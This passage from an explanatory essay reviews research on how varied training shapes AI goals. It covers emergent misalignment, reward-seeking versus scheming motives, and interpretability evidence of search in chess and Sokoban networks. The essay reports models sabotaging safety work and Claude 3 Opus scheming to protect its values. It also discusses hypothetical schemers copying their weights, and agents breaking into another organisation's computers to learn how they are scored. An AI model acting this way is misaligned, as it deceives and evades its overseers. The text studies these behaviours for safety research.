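If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and over the third 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. This average covers 298 agents, including others that had trained with a distracting object in the maze.

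Coherent preferences therefore don't require pretraining or much sophistication. A network drawn to crosses and, less strongly, to anything red would choose consistently. Like the coin experiments, this training left the goal ambiguous, and shape usually influenced what the agents pursued more than colour did.

Early goals also persisted after the agents trained on new ones. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Training raises both until the total reaches a target. As a simplified example, suppose the target is 4, all features start at 0, and training raises both values equally. The table shows the resulting values.

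| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first stage gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. A red cross is then worth 2, so the second stage only has to add 1 to red and 1 to cross. The agent ends up valuing crosses less than it would have without the first stage, and it still values diamonds at 2. In this example, it would choose a red diamond, worth 5, over a red cross, worth 4, even though it trained on red crosses most recently.

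The full model lets some features have more influence than others. From an agent's training history alone, it predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for a version that considered only the last stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 87.1%, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered more than when it had trained on them. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and every agent used the same type of network in the same kind of maze.

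In both the mazes and the language models, training on one thing affected others that the network treated as similar. The maze agents' preferences spread through colours and shapes. A language model can also connect insecure code with malice, a connection it presumably learned from text.

### Spread of traits and spread of skill

A trait can probably spread more easily than a skill because the model doesn't have to learn anything new for each setting where the trait appears. GPT-4o could already describe a bank robbery before it was trained on bad car advice, so the training only had to make it more likely to suggest one. In principle, choosing one of about a thousand personas takes only about ten bits of information, which even a simple reward signal can supply over a few dozen attempts. Learning how an unfamiliar website responds to each action takes much more information, none of which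 is in bad car advice.

The timing of emergent misalignment also suggests that traits and skills are separate. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models repeatedly during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before it became detectably misaligned. Stopping training at that point kept most of the skill without the broader misalignment.

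Jagadeesh and colleagues' results make the distinction less clear. Their training on beneficial traits also raised scores on a software engineering test by 7.1 percentage points and on a graduate-level science test by 4.7 points. A more careful model may make better use of skills it already has, and one that doesn't try to cheat may solve more programming problems. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the model also learned new skills.

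Suppose the delivery robot's developers first train it in thousands of varied buildings to go to any address. They then train it for a week in one building, where every parcel goes to the mail room. That week might be enough to make it take parcels to the mail room in every building, because it can already navigate them. The same week would not teach an untrained robot to navigate a hospital. So when we judge how varied a system's training was, we have to include the earlier stages. For a language model, these include pretraining, which is extremely varied.

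Most of the experiments on emergent misalignment also measured answers to questions, and a model that says AI should rule people has not acted to bring that about. MacDiarmid and colleagues observed attempts to sabotage safety work, which are closer to goal pursuit. Their work also suggests that a model's dispositions can differ between conversation and action. Dubiński and colleagues report that later safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

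The evidence that narrow training can redirect an existing ability to pursue goals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can create one. To test the role of pretraining directly, researchers would give the same narrow training to models whose pretraining differed only in variety. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models are more susceptible, but this is only indirect evidence because a larger model has not necessarily had more varied pretraining.

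## Does varied training favour pursuing reward itself?

The agents that ran past the coin had learned a substitute goal that matched the reward throughout training. Any substitute probably conflicts with the reward in some environment, so training in enough environments might remove every substitute and leave only the pursuit of whatever earns reward. The online essay *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* makes this argument, using "wrapper-mind" to mean a system in which a single fixed goal directs all the system's abilities.

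### Removing every substitute

The essay accepts that planning towards a goal is often slower than using heuristics and no better. A calculator, for example, does its job without having any goals. In a fairly simple environment, a collection of narrow drives could add up to something close to the rewarded goal. But if training moves a system between many complex environments, including some unlike any it has met before, those drives together will eventually lead it to miss out on reward, and training will correct it. The essay concludes that only a system that represents the rewarded goal and aims at it directly would need no further correction.

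The essay also argues that such a system would come to pursue nothing else. In some environments it will have few resources or little chance of success, so anything it puts toward another aim lowers its reward. A delivery robot with just enough battery to reach the mail room won't get there if it stops to look at fire extinguishers. After enough episodes like this, training should remove any tendency to stop.

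In the comments, the essay's author says that the argument doesn't predict a system that tries to seize control of its own reward signal, which is one meaning of "pursuing reward". In the maze experiments with cheese, it predicts an agent that looks for cheese rather than for the upper right corner, which is also different from seeking reward. An agent that wants cheese and an agent that wants the grader's approval earn the same reward in every maze where the grader works properly. More varied mazes therefore can't favour one over the other unless the grader sometimes makes mistakes or one goal is easier to learn.

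### Objections to the argument

One commenter objected that the argument risks being circular. If training produced a capable agent that pursued something other than reward, a defender could always reply that the environments hadn't been varied enough. If "varied enough" just means "varied enough to produce an agent that pursues reward", the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing.

The same commenter argued that behaviour in training doesn't settle what a system's goal is. A capable system with some other goal can earn reward as a means to that goal, and training can't distinguish it from a system whose goal is reward itself. The author replied that such a system has in effect become a reward-pursuer, and that as training covered more situations, there would be fewer in which it would stop pretending. But the situations outside training are practically unlimited, as the commenter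 pointed out, and a capable system could help bring about new ones.

More varied training also gives a system more information about what earns reward, but this could change the system's knowledge without changing its goals. The commenter imagined a system that knows the exact code of its reward function and uses this knowledge only to avoid further changes to its goals.

Training can also only reward what a system tries. Suppose a chess program has learned to protect its king, and developers start rewarding it only for sending the king out towards enemy pawns. If the program never makes such a move, it never receives the new reward, so the reward can't change its behaviour. In another of the commenter's examples, a program plays in two modes. Expert mode rewards only winning, while novice mode also rewards keeping the two sides' pieces balanced. The program quickly learns to keep the pieces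 balanced and avoid positions where either side could win. This habit stops it from learning to win in expert mode, so adding novice mode makes the program worse at earning the expert-mode reward.

These are thought experiments, but they show that the argument depends on thorough exploration as well as variety. The author accepted this, and expected that any training able to produce general intelligence would have to make agents curious. Another commenter argued that training might have no path to an agent that pursued reward directly, even if such an agent would need no further correction. A collection of drives that succeeded in every training environment would need no correction either.

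### A generator of heuristics

The author then defined "varied enough" in a way that avoids the circularity. Training is varied enough if the heuristics it requires can't all fit in the agent's memory, so the agent has to produce new ones as it goes. This resembles the earlier argument for general search procedures, but the author added that training should strengthen the heuristic generator mainly when the agent uses it to earn reward, so the generator and the rewarded goal should develop together.

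The author's example is an agent that races boats but also likes making elegant loops. If it uses its generator to find a faster way to finish and wins, the reward strengthens both the generator and the habit of using it for racing. Using the generator to find a more elegant loop earns no extra reward. After many races, the agent should have a powerful generator that it uses almost entirely to win.

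The first commenter replied that the generator could be a neutral tool that works on whatever goal the situation suggests. In a new video game with armed red and blue teams, an agent might try shooting at the other team because this worked in similar games. It could do this without a general goal of winning. Similarly, animals look for food, rest and safety, which help them reproduce, without having reproduction as an overall goal. An animal that found out it could clone itself would change its behaviour if it wanted as many descendants as possible, but not if it wanted food and rest.

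The revised argument is better evidence for general steering than for any particular goal. If a network can't store all the heuristics it needs, it has to produce some when it meets a new problem. But it could do this equally well for one fixed goal, for many goals that depend on the situation, or for whatever goal a user gives it. The author also conceded that the original argument hadn't considered agents that learn from signals other than a reward at the end of each episode. An agent that learns from its own mistakes and predictions could improve its skills in ways the reward doesn't favour.

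### Motives that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, another online essay, considers more generally which motives training would keep. It treats a system's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. The main example is a coding agent rewarded for the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate AI system that rates the output.

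This agent could earn the maximum reward with any of several very different motives. A reward-seeker would aim at the reward itself. The essay places it in a wider class of fitness-seekers, which aim at influence after deployment or at something that leads closely to it. A schemer would want something that deployment makes possible, such as a large number of paperclips years later, and would earn reward in order to be deployed. The agent could also have what the essay calls a kludge, a mixture of narrower drives, which might include one to pass tests, even wrong ones, and another to please the reward model. With the right balance of these drives, it would earn as much reward as it would with the other motives.

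These motives would lead to different behaviour after training. The essay describes an "honest test", in which developers credibly promise the agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew the developers would then try to train this tendency away. A fitness-seeker that wanted lasting influence would refuse, to avoid losing its chance of deployment. A schemer might also look for ways to gain power that don't depend on the developers, such as copying its weights to another computer. A kludge's behaviour would depend on which drives it contains.

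The reward doesn't distinguish between these motives, so which one training produces depends on other factors. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow drives, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. Narrow drives need the least reasoning, so pressure for speed favours kludges. A schemer that does nothing in training except earn reward might also lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker. The essay doesn't estimate how strong each factor is, so it doesn't establish which motive is most likely.

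Pursuing the goal that developers intend often earns slightly less than the maximum reward. If one test in 50 is wrong, an agent that insists on correct code could lose up to 2% of its test reward. The agent may still keep this goal, because training rarely continues until reward is fully maximised. According to the essay, many current models probably finish training without adopting reward hacks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried those hacks.

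### Variety in what earns reward

The essay gives a reason why variety should work against kludges. When an agent meets an environment that none of its narrow drives fits, it may still know which actions would earn reward. Training then strengthens whatever general motive leads it to take those actions. But the essay also notes that developers might use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one drive for each would be enough.

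The variety that matters here is therefore in what earns reward. A thousand programming tasks graded by tests all reward the same thing, so a drive to pass tests would do well on all of them. A drive to give the correct answer would likewise do well in all 400 of Zeng and colleagues' environments. Such a set could require many skills and still have an effective breadth of about one for motives. To favour reward-seeking over a kludge, training would need many graders that reward different things, preferably including some that reward behaviour at odds with the stated task.

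Even varied graders might produce drives that depend on the setting. The essay cites a model from Anthropic's research that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in chat. It also reports that Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, schemed to protect animal welfare in some settings and its commitment to harmlessness in others. Claude 3 Opus could have had both values all along, but these results show why scheming in one setting doesn't establish that a model has a single goal everywhere.

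The essay's model leaves out some important influences. Developers test their systems before deployment, and a strict reward-seeker might reveal itself in an honest test. This selects against reward-seeking, but it could also favour schemers that know how to pass. The order of training may also matter, because an agent penalised early on for a crude hack might never try a subtler version that would have worked. If many motives depend on accidents like this, we can't infer much about a system's motives from the final reward scheme.

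### A race between two ways of earning reward

*The behavioral selection model* says which motives could survive training, but not how quickly each would spread. *Physics of RL*, an online essay from March 2026, proposes a mathematical model of this. It sorts each attempt at a task into one of two types, depending on whether the system reasons about wanting reward. The expected reward in an environment is then

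p × r + (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, r is the average reward of those attempts, and l is the average reward of the others. The essay calls r the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill. If reward-seeking occurs in 1% of attempts and earns 0.8 on average, while other attempts earn 0.4, the expected reward is 0.404.

Training changes all three quantities. It raises p when reward-seeking attempts earn more than the others, and lowers p when they earn less. Both skills improve with practice, but each is practised only in its own type of attempt, so when p is 1%, the local skill is practised 99 times as often. An improvement in one environment can also carry over to others, by a different amount for each quantity.

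In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over in two ways. It can start with a large skill advantage that local heuristics are slow to match, or it can start with no advantage but improve quickly enough with practice to overtake them. If neither happens, local heuristics catch up while reward-seeking is still rare, and training then does not favour it.

Adding environments changes the speed of this race. Suppose there are n similar environments, and each change in one environment also produces a fraction c of that change in every other. An environment then gets its own change plus c from each of the n − 1 others, so the speed of learning is

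speed in one environment × (1 + c(n − 1))

If c is 0.1, learning is twice as fast with 11 environments as with one, and 11 times as fast with 101. If c is zero, adding environments doesn't change the speed of learning in any of them. Variety therefore speeds up the learning of behaviour that transfers between environments, but not of tricks that work in only one.

### How many environments reward-seeking needs

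*Physics of RL* uses the term "critical diversity" for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking prevails. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. The relation is close to a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer multiplies the critical diversity by a roughly constant factor.

A simplified case shows where this relation can come from. Suppose that reward-seeking attempts always earn 0.8. Other attempts earn 0.4 at first and improve steadily to 0.8 over 1,000 training steps, with no spillover between environments. The tendency to seek reward does spill over, with c = 0.1. At each step, the log-odds of reward-seeking, which is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), rises by

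0.05 × (1 + 0.1(n − 1)) × p(1 − p) × (r − l)

The factor p(1 − p) appears because a change in the log-odds has little effect on expected reward when one type of attempt is very rare. This makes rare behaviour slow to spread. While p is small, its growth at each step is proportional to p², so a tendency that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common. The tendency has only 1,000 steps to become common, because after that local tricks earn just as much reward.

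With one environment, reward-seeking that starts at 1% of attempts rises to only about 1.1% before the local tricks catch up. The table shows how many environments are needed for it to reach half of all attempts by that point.

| Reward-seeking at the start | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 |

These numbers depend on the values and learning rule chosen for the example. If the local tricks also had a spillover of 0.1, learning them would speed up by the same factor, and the number of environments would make no difference. If they transferred better than reward-seeking, adding environments would make it less likely to become dominant. Under a learning rule where the log-odds rose at the same speed however rare reward-seeking was, each tenfold drop in its starting rate would add a fixed number to the environments needed instead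 of multiplying them by ten.

*Physics of RL* also reports simulations with up to 10,000 different environments, each a point in a space of 4 or 100 dimensions. Skills transferred less between points further apart. Variety again favoured reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage in skill on average and transferred no worse than other skills. Equal transfer may be enough here because reward-seeking can happen to be common in one environment from the start and spread from there. The distances were rescaled to bring the thresholds into a convenient range, so the simulations show how the threshold changes but not how many environments a real system would need.

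### Doubts about the model

*Physics of RL* describes many of its assumptions as unrealistic. Real attempts don't divide neatly into two types, for example, and a system can reason about reward for only part of a task. The model also assumes that skills a system learns without thinking about reward don't help at all when it does think about reward. If a reward-seeking system could use those skills, reward-seeking would become dominant more easily.

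The simplified case also assumes that spillovers add up, so the thousandth office building helps reward-seeking spread as much as the second did. If the model learns the same lesson in many environments, the total effect would probably level off, and the effective breadth of the training set would matter more than n.

One commenter thought that the model should include the resources needed to learn and keep each skill. If reward-seeking could replace many local skills, training should favour it even if it started out very rare, because it would achieve the same performance with fewer resources. But if reward-seeking depends on local skills in every environment, it takes up extra resources without replacing any of those skills. For example, a delivery robot may work out that the grader rewards taking the parcel to the mail room, but it still needs the navigation skills to get there.

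This objection concerns whether reward-seeking has any advantage. Reasoning about the grader should help most when the instructions are unclear or the grader has exploitable flaws. If the instructions are clear and the grader is accurate, r and l may be about equal. The change in log-odds is then close to zero, and multiplying it by the number of environments makes little difference. Better graders might therefore prevent reward-seeking even in very varied training. Another commenter suggested rewarding systems for staying on task as well as for results, though this would add another grader for them to reason about.

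Reward-seeking is also not the only useful ability that transfers well between environments; as a commenter pointed out, arithmetic does too. The same equations would apply to any habit that raises reward in many environments, such as checking one's work, and the author mentions power-seeking as another possibility. The model therefore supports the more general prediction that variety favours habits that transfer. It doesn't show whether reasoning about reward is among the most useful of them. Another commenter thought it might be, because it could help a system discover good strategies, but added that narrower drives might make the best strategies easier to find.

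What counts as reward-seeking also caused some confusion. One commenter distinguished planning ahead from treating the grading process as something that can be changed. A system rewarded for improving a user's heart rate and step count might plan to force the user to exercise without considering how to alter its reward. The author replied that the model is meant only to separate systems that think about how they are graded from systems that just do what earns reward, not to separate good behaviour from bad. A reward-seeker might behave well in an unfamiliar situation if it considered what a good grader would reward there.

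Nobody has tested the theory's predictions about variety. *Physics of RL* suggests starting with tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a language model an advantage, and fine-tuning the model to reason this way more often. Researchers could then train it in one environment and measure how far each skill and the tendency to seek reward spread to others. If the theory is right, a model trained in more environments should need less of this initial fine-tuning for reward-seeking to take over. The comparisons of language-model agents can't replace this experiment. Xi and colleagues found that skills transferred poorly, but their scores don't show whether reasoning about the grader transferred any better.

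### Recognising reward-seeking

Some real systems reason about reward. *Physics of RL* says that its author and colleagues observed this in earlier research on preventing scheming, where it emerged without anyone deliberately producing it. This supports the assumption that the starting value of p can be above zero. But the essay also raises the possibility that the reasoning came from peculiarities of that training set-up. To connect the reasoning to variety, researchers would have to compare models whose training differed only in the number of environments or graders.

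Even a striking interest in the grader could have several explanations. Suppose hundreds of AI agents taking a test exchange messages and then break into another organisation's computers, mainly to find out how the test is scored.

We would expect reward-seekers to be interested in the scoring. However, a kludge could include a habit of finding out how a task is graded, because that would be useful in many training environments. A system that only wanted to complete the task could also look for the scoring rules if the instructions were unclear, though that wouldn't explain why it was willing to attack another organisation to find them. The behaviour fits less well with a careful schemer or a fitness-seeker that wanted lasting influence, because a conspicuous attack would put its deployment at risk, though either might misjudge that risk.

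Hundreds of agents acting alike would be weaker evidence of a shared motive than hundreds of independent cases, because agents that exchange messages can copy one another's plans. An honest test, which credibly offers the agents a high score for doing something useless, would be more informative. If they accepted the offer in settings unlike their training environments, a general desire for reward would be a better explanation than a habit of looking up the scoring rules.

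## What do trained networks contain, search or heuristics?

A delivery robot that gets round every trolley might be comparing routes or following many rules about trolleys. Researchers often can't tell which from its behaviour alone, but they can sometimes find out by looking inside the network. They have found some networks that clearly search, others that clearly use heuristics, and at least one that does both.

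As a network processes an input, it computes numbers called activations. In probing, researchers train a simple model to predict something from these numbers, such as where the robot will turn next. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes. They can delete some activations (ablation), swap in activations from a different input (patching), or push them in a chosen direction (steering). If changing a supposed plan sends the robot down a different corridor, the plan affects its behaviour.

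### Arithmetic in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They patched in activations from other problems to find which parts of each model affected the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model they examined most closely, these parts accounted for 96% of its arithmetic performance. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer did most of the computation.

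Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and made every answer in that range more likely. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons as heuristics of this kind. Each rule fits too many answers to identify the right one, but several together can. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those below 165. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three.

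Deleting the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the sums that heuristic applied to. In another of the models, deleting 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The deletions had this effect from the earliest point in training at which that model did arithmetic well, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier, more general method. The results are evidence against the models using either a memorised table of answers or a single exact procedure such as column subtraction.

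These models had learned from large, varied collections of text, with no extra training on arithmetic. By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues cite work in which much smaller networks trained only on arithmetic learned exact algorithms. Training on many subjects therefore doesn't guarantee a general procedure within each one, perhaps because sums make up so little of ordinary text that perfecting them barely improves a model's overall training performance. The method learned may also depend on how numbers are represented. These models treat a number such as 226 as one symbol, and a model that processes each digit separately might learn a different method.

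### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact fit. They then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

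where F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues study how a model adapts to a new task rather than examining its activations. A model that already used Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. They fine-tuned the transformer on true forces, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none physically sensible. In one sample, the force depended only on one body's mass, and in another it depended only on the other body's mass. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

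Accurate predictions across millions of instances therefore don't show that a network uses the simple law behind them. The ten million solar systems were all instances of one task, and that task didn't require Newton's law. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from geometric patterns such as ellipses, without using force. The test may also have been somewhat harsh. A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so tracking it would hardly have improved the model's predictions, even though the force depends on it.

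Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the models often produced a wrong board that still allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. The original training had only required them to predict moves, and different boards can allow the same moves.

### Looking ahead in chess

The best-known evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. They tested whether the network, when choosing a move, already represented the move it would make after the opponent's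 reply.

A probe identified this follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Patching the activations for the square where the follow-up piece would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For the unrelated square with the largest effect, the average was 0.55. In these positions, then, the network represents possible later moves and uses that information to choose its current move, rather than only matching patterns on the current board to a good move.

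Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, which a stricter definition of search would require. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it does. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the alternative. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, counting both players' moves. But the network components involved varied with the type of position. One that was very important when the opponent would capture the piece that had just moved mattered less in other positions. The network may therefore have several related ways of looking ahead instead of one.

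The network was trained on only one game, though on an enormous variety of positions. It also learned to choose moves by imitating the results of a search program, not directly from wins and losses, so it is weaker evidence that outcome-based training alone produces look-ahead.

### Planning in Sokoban

Agents that play Sokoban provide a better test. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, without giving them a planning program or a model of the game. The best design had a grid-shaped memory that matched the board, and it repeated its computation three times before each move. It solved 99% of new levels. When agents had to wait before their first move, they solved about 5%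 more of the medium-difficulty levels, as we would expect if they used the time to plan.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves. For each square, their probes predicted which way the agent would later push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving.

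Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the agent's activations to represent the long route. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. These results show that the plans influence what the agent does.

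Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent:

- The network starts short pieces of route at the boxes and at the targets, then extends them towards each other a few squares at a time.
- A wall produces a negative signal that travels back along the route and erases it, which leaves room for an alternative.
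- If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

The network stores these routes in 59 of its channels, each of which is a grid of numbers covering the board. Erasing the contents of those channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The agent had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of the mechanism to get it to solve a 40-by-40 level, by strengthening the connections that lengthen routes.

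Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a real example of mesa-optimisation, or inner search. It optimises something slightly different from the reward. The agent loses reward with each step, but the strength of a route's signal doesn't reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that one joins up first, and the researchers could make it choose the longer one. On a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, these signals might not count as an explicit objective. Either way, inner search can exist without general steering, since this agent's search plans how to push boxes and nothing suggests that the agent could use it for anything else.

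### Changing the number of levels

Guez and colleagues also tested variety directly by training agents on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 Sokoban levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones, but network size also mattered. With 10,000 levels, the generalisation gap was 6.5 percentage points for a larger network and 33.5 for a smaller one. The larger network had only about 17% more parameters but did about three times as much computation. This fits the view that a general procedure needs computing time more than storage, which is the basis of the compute objection to inner search.

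Agents trained on 1,000 levels also solved fewer of their own training levels. Guez and colleagues think a larger training set acts as a curriculum, as it seemed to in the Procgen games.

These results describe behaviour, so they don't show whether the agents trained on few levels planned badly or not at all. Bush and colleagues inspected an agent trained on the largest set and left the influence of training conditions to future work. Using their probes on agents trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels would show much more directly how variety affects the mechanisms agents learn. The experiments on Markov chains did link the number of tasks to particular circuits, but those networks only made predictions.

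Comparing the networks in this section suggests that the kind of variety matters. The language models had by far the broadest training and used heuristics for arithmetic, while the network that most clearly plans was trained on a single puzzle game, Sokoban. Sokoban levels look alike but need different solutions, and one plausible push can make a level unsolvable. This kind of variety may favour search more than a wide range of subjects does. But the networks also differ in size, design and training method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

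### Search and heuristics in one network

Even the networks that search rely on learned, game-specific heuristics to do it. The Sokoban agent tends to extend a route in a straight line and turns mainly when something is in the way. Leela has dozens of components specialised for the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and uses them to compute the consequences of future moves.

Heuristics can also overrule the result of look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified the move Leela's network ranked highest after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the winning move highest at an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. Its look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but 87.3% of them required a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves.

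To test whether this preference was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved, so giving threats more weight sometimes helped.

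The puzzle positions probably never came up in training. If they had, the search program that the network learned to imitate would have given the winning move 93.1% of the weight on average. Caution is sensible in ordinary games, but the network also played cautiously in these unusual positions, where it was a mistake. A system can therefore contain a working search procedure and still fail in unfamiliar situations because a heuristic overrides the result of the search.

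Language models can also search over several passes through the network by writing out intermediate steps. A model that can't reliably add two long numbers in a single pass can write out the addition column by column. Heuristics may supply each digit, but the written steps follow an exact algorithm. A model can also write down a possible route, notice that it goes through a locked door, and try another. Sandmann and colleagues describe reasoning models as searching through possible chains of thought, and note that reinforcement learning then trains the successful chains back into the model.

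Researchers who inspect only the computation behind one word could find nothing but heuristics and miss a search that the model carries out over many words of written reasoning. Written reasoning is easier to read than activations, but as with activations, researchers need to edit it and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may not have produced it.

### Limits of looking inside

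A failure to find search is weak evidence that a network doesn't search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported strong evidence that an agent used plans but very limited evidence that it searched for them. Taufeeque and colleagues later found the mechanisms in the same network that extend, erase and choose between routes.

Positive findings also depend on the researchers' choices. Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into predefined types of heuristic, and different types might have revealed more structure. Even in the small Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

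The largest language models are much harder to explain. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described his Google DeepMind team's move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using methods it could test on concrete safety problems. He drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model was aware of being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The largest models also have some of the most varied training, so researchers know least about the mechanisms of the systems where variety should have had the greatest effect.

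## Is a large enough library of heuristics equivalent to general goal pursuit?

Nobody can yet say in detail what the largest models contain, but this may not matter. A library of heuristics that handled every building, address and obstacle as well as a planner does would deliver the same parcels. If it stored a separate response to every situation, it would be impossibly large. A library that combines its rules can be far smaller, but the mechanism that chooses the combinations may itself be the capacity for general goal pursuit.

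### Acting alike everywhere

Suppose two delivery robots would take the same action in every situation they could meet, but one chooses by comparing routes and the other by looking up each move in a table. General goal pursuit is a matter of behaviour, so if one robot has it, the other does too.

The philosopher Ned Block described the best-known machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was writing about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. The machine finds a conversation on the list that begins like the current one and types the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had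 done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Others have disputed this conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) doubts that we can dismiss the machine's intelligence. If scientists ever wrote a program that modelled a human mind, they could convert it into a table automatically, much as programmers store results in advance to make software faster. McDermott argues that anyone who thought the original program had mental states should accept that the table had them too.

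This dispute is about whether the machine has a mind. Someone worried about what the machine might persuade people to do doesn't need to settle that question, because its effect on them depends on what it types.

### The size of the table

A table that covers everything needs an entry for each possible history of what has happened so far. If a robot passes 20 doors and each may be open or shut, there are 2²⁰ histories, or about a million. With 100 doors, there are about 10³⁰. If outcome-based training had to fill in the 100-door table by trying each history once, at a billion a second, it would take more than 30 trillion years.

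Conversation has far more possibilities. Block cited an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them made sense. An hour-long test with 100 sentences would then allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. McDermott made a more detailed estimate, assuming messages of up to 500 characters made up mostly of common words. The judge could type about 10³⁶⁷ different messages on each turn, which gives more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ positions after 50 turns. For comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a cubic Planck length is far smaller than an atom.

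Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was using it to refute a definition of intelligence. That reply doesn't help someone who expects training to produce such a library. Block also suggested that a smaller machine, combining some stored conversations with a "bag of tricks", might do as well as an ordinary, easily distracted person.

McDermott objects that the tricks would have to account for nearly all of the reduction in the table's size. Suppose the judge gives a name and says that a question about it will follow. A pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program that stores the name and retrieves it later needs only one. This removes many branches, but it hardly reduces a number like 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, so the programmers would need many more such devices, including ways to handle grammar, meaning and changes of topic. A program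 small enough to build would no longer be a table with a few additions.

### Combining skills

A library can also reuse its parts instead of storing whole histories. Suppose a robot has 50 skills, such as opening a door, calling a lift and backing out of a dead end. It can arrange them into 6.25 million (50⁴) sequences of four. Similarly, the language models that did arithmetic by combining overlapping rules got many answers from few rules.

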